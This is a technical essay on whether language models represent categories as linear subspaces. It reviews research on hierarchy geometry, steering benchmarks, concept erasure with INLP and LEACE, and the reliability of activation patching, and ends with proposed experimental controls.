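Park and colleagues also report that adding a contrast between two parent categories to the context vector shifts the odds between words of those categories but barely shifts the odds within a subcategory. This result is not fully independent evidence, because it measures the same geometry in another way. In the formula above, the change in log odds is a dot product between the added vector and a difference of unembedding vectors, whatever the context is.

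The method is also limited to concepts whose members are single tokens, according to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). It can't handle the fact that Babe Ruth is a baseball player, for example, because the name takes several tokens.

### Random words can look the same

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles and simplices appear almost everywhere, including where they should mean nothing. They ran the original code on a set of emotion words and on five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred unrelated words each. The plots looked much the same as the originals. Words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect them to be negative. The nonsense categories formed a simplex, as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish had. Even an untrained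 model with random unembedding vectors produced similar plots.

They attribute the orthogonality to whitening, which pushes the word vectors towards being mutually orthogonal, and to the high dimension of the space, where even random vectors are nearly orthogonal. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from 0 by about 0.02. A small set of points in so many dimensions also almost always forms a simplex.

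A small example shows how a made-up hierarchy can satisfy the theorem. Suppose the words a, b and c have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and call the three together "bleggs". With Park and colleagues' scaling, the blegg vector is the average, (a + b + c)/3. Take a alone as a subcategory. Its difference from the blegg vector is (2a − b − c)/3, and the dot product of this difference with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The subcategory passes the test because its word is also one of the parent's words, whatever the words mean. (Golechha and colleagues' own version uses the sum a + b + c instead of the average. That gives −2 instead of 0, but the corrected example supports their point.)

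Kiho Park, the first author of the criticized paper, replied with four comparisons:

| Comparison | Is child − parent orthogonal to the parent? |
|---|---|
| Real concepts, each paired with a random parent | no |
| Shuffled word vectors, with the child's words still included in the parent's | yes |
| Shuffled word vectors, with child and parent estimated from separate words | no |
| Real word vectors, with child and parent estimated from separate words | yes |

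The random parents show that high dimension alone does not explain the pattern. If a child and a parent are orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine between child − parent and the parent is −0.71, not 0. The difference is orthogonal to the parent only if the child's component along the parent equals the parent vector. The shuffled vectors confirm that shared words can produce this effect without any meaning, as in the "blegg" example. But the last two rows show that shared words alone do not explain the pattern in real vectors, because removing those words destroys it only for the shuffled ones.

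Park's reply supports the result about hierarchy, though in a modest form. Words for mammals that the researchers never used to estimate "animal" still have the full animal component, which is largely what the held-out test had already shown. The support for the simplices is weaker, because Park defends them as a consequence of the definitions, not as a surprising observation. One reader commented on the critics' earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, that randomly drawn tokens also formed simplices, but smaller ones than animals did, so the size of a simplex may carry information that its form does not.

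The two sides also disagreed about opposites. Park estimated the cosine between the vectors for sadness and joy at 0.22, and argued that the critics' plot had not included a vector for joy. According to the critics, Park and colleagues also pointed out that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so their vectors need not point in opposite directions. That is a reasonable view of next-word prediction, but it means that reversing the vector for sadness won't necessarily produce joy.

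### Hierarchy from word counts

The hierarchy may have a simpler origin than the requirements Park and colleagues impose on a concept vector. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near one another. Words that are close in WordNet also tend to occur together in text. If this tendency declines with WordNet distance in certain ways, the leading components of word2vec vectors separate the broad branches first and the finer ones later.

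Four words are enough to show why. Suppose the dot product of each vector with itself is 1, the dot product within a branch (dog with cat, robin with eagle) is 0.6, and the dot product across branches is 0.2. The matrix of these numbers has the following components, where the energy is the sum of the words' squared dot products with the component:

| Component | dog | cat | robin | eagle | Energy |
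|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | + | + | + | + | 2.0 |
| mammals against birds | + | + | − | − | 1.2 |
| dog against cat | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| robin against eagle | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.4 |

A truncated category subspace for "animal" would thus keep what the animals share and the broad split before it kept any differences between individual species. The version presented at ICML 2026 reports the same order in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B.

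The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but does not have to come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. Its results also make the geometry weaker evidence of how a language model works, because simple word counts produce the same pattern in word2vec.

### Steering with points from a recovered shape

Separating a category's members from other words does not show which region of the space belongs to the category. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests a proposed region by drawing points from it, inserting them into a model and checking what the model writes. The paper compares ten methods on six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years.

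GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each member of a concept, each ending with that member, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The researchers removed the last word and recorded the model's hidden state just before it, at one middle-to-late layer. Each method then fitted a shape to these states. Two methods find a single direction. Five find an affine subspace, which consists of all points

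s = b + Lq

where the offset b is the mean of the concept's hidden states, the columns of L are the basis directions and q is any list of coefficients. Another method uses several directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features. The remaining two use one cluster from a large mixture of Gaussian distributions and, for ordered concepts, a curve.

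To test an affine subspace, the researchers drew random coefficients q and computed s. While the model answered an unrelated request, they replaced its hidden state h with

(1 − α)h + αs

and let the strength α fade as the text went on. They used 30 points for each of five test requests. Another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, then scored the text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it was fluent and whether it followed the request. A fourth score measured diversity, so that a method that only ever produced cats would do badly on "animals". The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any one of them is low.

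The researchers repeated this for ten splits of the data. For the four concepts with subcategories, half of the splits left out an entire subcategory, such as birds, and the other half left out individual members. The table gives the average scores for Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and two sizes of Gemma 3, with ranges where several methods share a row.

| Method | Gemma 1B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B |
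|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five affine subspaces | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| Two single directions | 0.68–1.04 | 1.02–1.14 | 0.78–1.10 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| One cluster of a Gaussian mixture | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Shapes fitted to input vectors of the words alone | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
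| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The affine subspaces outperformed the single directions in every model. They also produced category members that were not in the data. With Gemma-3-1B, factor analysis, an affine method, produced an average of 72 unseen animals and 76 unseen vehicles, while one single-direction method produced 6 and 4. A subspace fitted to a partial list can thus cover other members of the category, as a category subspace should.

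Prompting did poorly in the smallest model because the model often left the concept out, but it beat every other method on average in the three larger models. In Llama, even the affine subspaces scored below 1 out of 2 for expressing the concept, while prompting scored 1.98. A good score in this test shows that a region contains usable points, but a poor score is harder to interpret because it may result from the way the points enter the model.

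### The offset and the number of dimensions

Appapogu and colleagues also ran the affine methods with the offset b set to zero. Scores fell for every method in all four models. This result is directly relevant to the plain span, which also has no offset, although the zero-offset methods are not quite the same as the plain span.

The earlier category with members (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) shows the difference, since it allows three subspaces:

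| Subspace | Contains the members? | Contains the origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Affine: the line through both members | yes | no |
| The same line with the offset removed: all multiples of (1, −1, 0) | no | yes |
| Plain span: all vectors (x, y, 0) | yes | yes |

Principal component analysis centres the data first, so removing the offset leaves the subspace in the middle row. That subspace contains neither member, so its poor results are unsurprising. Appapogu and colleagues did not test a plain span of the uncentred states, which would include the mean. But that span would also include every multiple of the mean, including its negative and the origin, so someone sampling from it would still need the offset to know where to look.

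The importance of the directions in L varies by model. In Gemma-3-1B, random points scattered around the mean in all directions scored 1.39, not far below the affine subspaces. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that much of the affine advantage comes from the offset rather than the basis. In the other three models, the same random points scored between 0.31 and 0.63, so the basis matters a great deal. Part of that drop reflects broken text, since fluency fell to 0.64 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen. In Gemma-3-27B, the text stayed fairly fluent but rarely expressed the concept.

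The number of directions mattered less. The researchers tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the affine methods' scores were fairly stable over that range, with slight gains for some concepts. A line through the concept's mean therefore seems to capture much of what a 16-dimensional affine subspace captures. This qualifies the researchers' conclusion that categories need subspaces instead of single directions. The single-direction methods also lack an offset, so their low scores don't show that one dimension is too few.

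MAxBench therefore supports the claim that a category's subspace has few dimensions, provided the subspace is affine. It doesn't establish that the category's members vary in only a few directions, since a few could be enough to steer a model even if the members differ in hundreds. The test also used only one layer of each model and a language model as the judge.

### A subspace that forms while the model reads examples

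In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a subspace that a model uses during a task. They gave models descriptions paired with the matching words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the answer is "moon". The test covered 1,854 concrete objects. Llama-3.1 70B produced the exact word 75% of the time with one example pair and 88% of the time with 24.

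From about the middle of the network on, the leading directions of the hidden states stayed similar from one layer to the next. The researchers extracted the part these layers share, which they call the conceptual subspace. They then used the projection onto this subspace to change hidden states in four ways.

1. **Patching.** They corrupted the prompt, then restored only the part of the hidden state inside the subspace from a run with the correct prompt. After corrupted example descriptions, this recovered up to 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word. After corrupted example words it recovered up to 88%, and after a corrupted final description up to 98%.
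2. **Ablation.** They removed the part inside the subspace. At the most sensitive layers, the log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1, which means that its probability dropped to less than 37% of its former value.
3. **Isolation.** They kept only the part inside the subspace. The model performed almost normally, except when they did this in the final layers.
4. **Transfer.** They took the difference between two concepts, such as the step from one object to another, from a prompt with one set of examples. They rotated it to fit the subspace for another set of examples and added it there. This shifted the model's answer towards the second object nearly as well as a difference taken from the same prompt.

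Random subspaces of the same dimension had much smaller effects. This control is fairly easy to beat, because the method selects directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, and a random subspace contains less of that variation. Even so, the patching and isolation results are hard to explain unless the subspace carries most of the information about the answer. Ablating the subspace did not destroy performance, so the model can also reach the answer without it.

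However, this is one subspace for all 1,854 objects, from animals to furniture. This result shows that a model can do a task within a linear subspace, but not that "animal" or "furniture" has its own subspace inside it. The shared subspace also isn't especially small, since the number of components needed to hold 95% of the variance rose sharply in the middle layers, where the subspace appears.

*Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) finds more compression on simpler tasks, such as naming antonyms or a country's capital. In six models, 30 components accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variance in hidden states with thousands of dimensions. But the prompts repeated the same short question-and-answer format, so their hidden states would vary less than those for ordinary text.

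They also looked for components where an answer's coordinate is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the question word and the final separator, which comes just before the answer. They then changed the separator's hidden state along the three best-fitting components. On two of three tasks, this changed the answer in 70% to 100% of trials in every model they tested, compared with at most 25% for the three worst-fitting components. On the third task, naming a product's company, the best-fitting components changed the answer in all trials for three models but in only 9% for Gemma-3-27B. As in Xu and colleagues' study, these subspaces are specific to a task rather than a category.

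### Days of the week on a circle

Some categories have a shape that a flat subspace does not describe. Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the days of the week lie roughly on a circle inside language models, in calendar order. In Appapogu and colleagues' account of the experiment, replacing the angle for one day with the angle for another changes the model's predictions accordingly.

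A circle fits in a plane, so this result doesn't contradict the claim of few dimensions. In an idealized version, day number k, counting from Monday as 0, is at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

and two dimensions contain the whole week. But the plane also contains the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every day, and points far outside it. Knowing the plane is not enough to know where the days are.

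MAxBench includes a method that uses the curve itself. It finds the average hidden state for each day, draws a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and samples points along it. The scores for days of the week are:

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
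| Five affine subspaces | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Two single directions | 1.33 | 1.15–1.39 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Appapogu and colleagues write that the curve is the best method overall for days of the week when it has all seven. In this table, it is clearly ahead only for Gemma-3-27B, where it also beats prompting. In Llama, it is behind all five affine subspaces. The second row is a fairer comparison because the affine methods also had some days left out. In that row, the curve has no advantage in any of the three models.

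The circle may still be the better description of how the model arranges the days, but a flat region around the right centre works about as well for making a model mention a day. Fitting a curve also requires items that have an order, which animals and countries don't.

### Little evidence on set operations

None of these experiments forms the union or intersection of two categories. Park and colleagues come closest because they study hierarchies, in which one category includes another, as "animal" includes "mammal". But inclusion works in opposite ways for spans of words and for concept vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the mammal words span a line and the animal words span the plane that contains it, so the narrower category has the smaller subspace. With concept vectors, "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus another vector, so the narrower category needs an extra direction.

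A researcher who uses the sum space to form a union of concept vectors can therefore narrow the category instead. If (1, 0) represents "animal" and (0, 1) represents what distinguishes mammals from animals in general, the two vectors together describe only mammals. Xiong's attribute profiles have the same property, since a category with more attributes has fewer members.

The days of the week show that set operations can fail even when the claims of linear readout and few dimensions both hold. On the idealized circle, a flat boundary can separate any one day from the other six, and all seven fit in a plane. But Monday and Tuesday span that plane, so every other day also scores 1 in "Monday or Tuesday". Wednesday, for example, equals about 1.25 × Tuesday − Monday. If the circle's centre is away from the origin, as the importance of the offset suggests, three days are needed to span the space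 instead of two, and "Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday" includes the whole week.

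## What a category subspace can show about how a model works

An interpretability researcher who builds a subspace for "animal" from a model's hidden states wants it to hold all of the model's information about whether something is an animal and little else, and wants the model to use it. Steering tests such as MAxBench show only that states from a region can influence the output, not that the model relies on that region when it processes ordinary text.

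### Reading a concept inside and outside the subspace

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose four measures for the first two properties. They split each vector into the part inside the subspace and the remainder, then train a linear classifier, called a probe, on each part.

| Measure | What the probe predicts | From which part | Ideal result |
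|---|---|---|---|
| retention | the concept | inside | as accurate as with the full vector |
| leakage | the concept | remainder | no better than guessing |
| purity | a second concept | inside | as many errors as guessing |
| interference | a second concept | remainder | no more errors than with the full vector |

An example with four words in two dimensions shows why retention alone is not enough. Gender lies along (1, 1) and royalty along (1, −1).

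| Word | Vector | First coordinate removed | Direction (1, 1) removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| king | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| woman | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (−0.5, −1.5) | (0, −1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The first coordinate separates the male words from the female ones perfectly, but the second does too, so the first has 100% leakage. A researcher who measured only retention could mistake the first coordinate for the gender subspace. The line along (1, 1) has the same retention and no leakage, and removing it leaves royalty intact.

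Naowarat and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy in BERT. They used vectors for short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They fitted the subspaces, trained the probes and tested them on separate data. The table gives the results for the gender subspace as percentages.

| Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
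| Random directions | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Class averages | 99.2 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| Covariance with the labels | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

Logistic regression and discriminant analysis look for directions that separate the classes well, while the other three methods look for directions in which the class averages differ. A probe can predict gender almost perfectly from any of the five resulting subspaces. But even after the subspaces found by logistic regression and discriminant analysis are removed, a probe can still predict gender almost perfectly from what remains. Several subspaces therefore contain gender information, and a researcher who studied the geometry of one might reach a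 different conclusion by studying another.

The profession subspaces are less exclusive. Erasing the LEACE subspace for profession raises the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, so the two concepts overlap. Size also matters, because a random subspace of the same kind predicts profession with 53.4% accuracy, compared with 30.0% for always guessing the most common profession.

The results are worse when the subspace is fitted to a sample of an open-ended set. Naowarat and colleagues fitted a speaker subspace in HuBERT, a speech model, to 40 people and tested it on 40 others. With LEACE, the probe identified the speaker 48.9% of the time from inside the subspace and 54.4% from the remainder, compared with 79.9% from the full vector. When they fitted the subspace to 1,172 people and allowed it 700 of the 768 dimensions, accuracy was 79.0% inside and 3.7% outside, but the subspace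 then also held nearly all the information about speech sounds. A list of animals is also a sample, and the animals on it may differ from each other along different directions than other animals do.

### What remained after removing the gender direction

The best-known warning about incomplete removal comes from attempts to make word embeddings less biased. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from the vectors of words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". A later method trained GloVe to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which a user could drop.

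Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, measured before the removal, and sorted their new vectors into two clusters without using the labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words with the first method and 85.6% with the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

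This happens because removing one direction barely changes most similarities between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. For category subspaces, a good score along a direction is therefore no evidence that the direction holds all the information.

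### Erasing by repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the space orthogonal to the classifier's direction, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

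After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier for gender bias fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten differences between hand-picked words, such as "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network could still predict the bias with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds, because INLP removes only the information that a linear classifier can use.

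INLP can also remove too much. In the four-word example, if the first classifier uses only the first coordinate, the second uses the second coordinate, and two rounds remove everything, including royalty. It would have been enough to remove (1, 1), the direction between the average male vector, (1.25, 0.75), and the average female vector, (−0.75, −1.25). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection of this kind protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changes the nearest neighbours of unrelated words less.

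### LEACE and what "linearly erased" means

*LEACE* (2023) shows why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same average vector. The "if" direction holds because, with a convex loss such as the one used in logistic regression, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss on the class's average vector. If all classes share that average, the predictor can do no better than always guessing its output for that vector.

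Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average:

LEACE(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − mean)

LEACE subtracts the mean from x, applies the whitening map W, and uses P to keep only the directions that correlate with the labels. It then undoes the whitening with W⁺ and subtracts the result from the original x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a concept with two classes, this removes at most one direction in the whitened space. In the four-word example, LEACE removes exactly the (1, 1) component.

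The guarantee is narrower than the word "erased" suggests:

- **It covers average loss, not every threshold.** Suppose the members of a category have the values −1, −1 and 2 on some line, and three other words all have 0. Both groups average 0, but the rule "below −0.5 is a member" is right for five of the six words.
- **It covers the whole dataset, not its parts.** If royal men have the value 1 and royal women −1, while other men have −1 and other women 1, the averages for men and women are both 0. Among royals alone, gender is still perfectly readable.
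- **It covers only the data used to fit it.** For speech sounds in HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues measured a leakage of 29.6% on new data, where guessing would give 7.8%.
- **It does not cover nonlinear classifiers**, and a language model is nonlinear.

### Erasing a category's span is a different operation

None of these methods removes the span of a list of words, and doing so doesn't linearly erase the category. Projecting the toy words onto the orthogonal complement of Colour gives:

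| Word | On the colour list? | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| red | yes | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| orange | yes | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| apple | no | (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| sunset | no | (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| chair | no | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Every listed colour is now at the origin and every other word is somewhere else, so membership is easier to detect than before. The two groups' averages also differ, since the non-members average (0, 0, 0, 0.33). Removing only the direction between the groups' original averages would make the averages equal and keep "red" and "orange" distinct. Removing the whole span erases the differences between members, which a researcher may want to keep, but not the difference between members and non-members, which it was meant to erase.

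### Does the model use the information?

A probe can read information that the model does not use. Erasing a concept while the model runs tests more directly whether the model uses it. *LEACE* describes such a test for parts of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and affected them most at layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. A researcher who used only INLP would have located the concept's influence at the wrong layer, probably because INLP also removed other information.

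The same paper erases part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models and measures how well they then predict text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Erased at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| a random subspace of equal dimension | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| parts of speech, with an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
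| *for comparison: word frequencies alone* | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The models depend on something in the erased directions. But after erasure with LEACE, Pythia predicts worse than a table of word frequencies, which ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information cannot explain so large a drop, so the erasure must also have disrupted the model in other ways. The random subspace is a weak control for this kind of damage, as it was in Xu and colleagues' study.

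### How an intervention can mislead

Instead of erasing a component, a researcher can patch it with its value from a different input, as Xu and colleagues did. Even if swapping the component inside a subspace changes the answer as expected, the model may not store the concept there.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a three-unit network in which this conclusion fails. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

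y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input affects the output only through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which has no h₃ component, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference has a component of (2, 2, 0) along this direction. Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the x = 5 run because the patch uses the difference in the first unit to change the second.

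They looked for this in GPT-2 using unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John then gives something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimizes a subspace so that patching it changes the output in the intended way, to train a single direction to carry the order of the names. They did this both in the hidden units of one feed-forward block, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

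| What they replaced | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and replacing everything does not produce a similar effect. In the residual stream, the direction passes both checks.

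### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that good directions also fail the check in the second row. In the toy network, they split h₃ = (0, 0, 1) into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the true pathway fails the check.

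That calculation leaves the second part at its reduced length. A patch along a direction needs a vector of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length gives the full 5. (Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse.) But the misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because the output depends on only one direction of this hidden layer. So their broader point holds for the toy network, where the check cannot distinguish the true pathway from the false one.

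Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The patch in the feed-forward block changed GPT-2's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently shifts the odds by nearly half matters. Wu and colleagues also object that a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which was tested on new names and sentence patterns.

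Both teams find a useful direction in the residual stream and almost none in the feed-forward block, so they disagree mostly about what to call the second result. Makelov and colleagues also support their reading by showing that they could find an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can hardly show what the block learned.

### Compare the part with the whole

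Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a simpler check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction raises the output by 4, the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0) lowers it by 4, and h₃ raises it by 4, for a total of 4. Because the effects add, one part can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

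Intervening on a learned subspace often moves a model's answer further than replacing the entire input does. In six small models judging film reviews, intervening on one direction trained with the usual DAS objective moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a subspace carries the concept. Even the good direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a slightly inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for full replacement.

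*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows, for a wide range of methods, that patched states are often unlike any that the model produces naturally. To measure how often this leads to a wrong conclusion, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, modified four language models by planting hidden pathways, which were inactive on all the test prompts. When the pathways worked through visibly abnormal activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a pronoun task depended mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on it when the search could not use the directions that carry the genuine signal. The detector is unreliable for pathways that keep every unit in its normal range, so the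 low figures are inconclusive.

The span of a word list is less prone to this problem than DAS, because no training procedure selects it for its effect on the output, but it has other weaknesses.

### Limits of a subspace built from words

The researcher chooses the words, and a different choice can give a different subspace. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) attempted to reproduce a study that traced instability in bias subspaces to the selection, order, pairing and similarity of the seed words. A plain span does not depend on order or pairing, but it does depend on selection, as the large angles between subspaces from small samples of phrases showed.

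The span of a category's word vectors also includes the differences between them, so it doesn't isolate what the words have in common. Patching the "animal" subspace from a sentence about a sparrow into one about a trout would change which animal the model represents, so a change in the model's answer wouldn't show that the subspace carries the property of being an animal.

A subspace built from a model's input embeddings provides little evidence about the middle layers, where the same directions need not have the same role. A claim about a particular layer requires hidden states from that layer.

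A high membership score shows that a word's vector is similar to the vectors of the words on the category's list. "Nest" may score well for "bird", though a nest isn't a bird, because the two words occur in the same texts. Word2vec also has clear category structure, so finding such structure in a language model doesn't show that the model has a concept of birds that it applies when it reasons.

### Minimum controls

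Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a subspace built from 40 bird names represents "bird" in a certain layer. Four controls would rule out the most likely alternative explanations:

1. **Random word sets.** As a baseline for the scores, build many subspaces from 40 random nouns of similar frequency, with the same centring and number of components.
2. **Held-out members.** Score birds that are not on the list. Repeat this with different halves of the list, and measure the angles between the resulting subspaces.
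3. **Near misses.** Include bats and aeroplanes, which also fly, and words such as "nest" and "feather". If these score as high as unseen birds, the subspace represents a topic or an attribute.
4. **A causal test.** Patch the component while the model answers questions that depend on being a bird, along with questions that don't. Compare the effect with that of the whole state and with random subspaces that contain equally much variance.

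Probes on the inside and the remainder belong with the second and third controls. If a probe predicts "bird" as well from the remainder as from the inside, the subspace contains information about birds but isn't the only one that does.

### What the method is still good for

Computing a category subspace takes only a list of members and a few lines of linear algebra, so it is a quick way to explore a model before running tests that need more computation. The subspace can help identify missing members, reveal that a list mixes two senses, or show in which layers a category's words become more alike. Its leading components can also serve as candidate directions for a causal test, so the directions don't have to be found by training on the same effect the test measures.

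If bird words outside the seed list score no higher than unrelated nouns across many choices of seed words, the layer probably has no compact linear subspace that a list of birds can recover. The layer might still encode the category another way, such as by a threshold along a single direction, which a classifier trained on both birds and non-birds could find.
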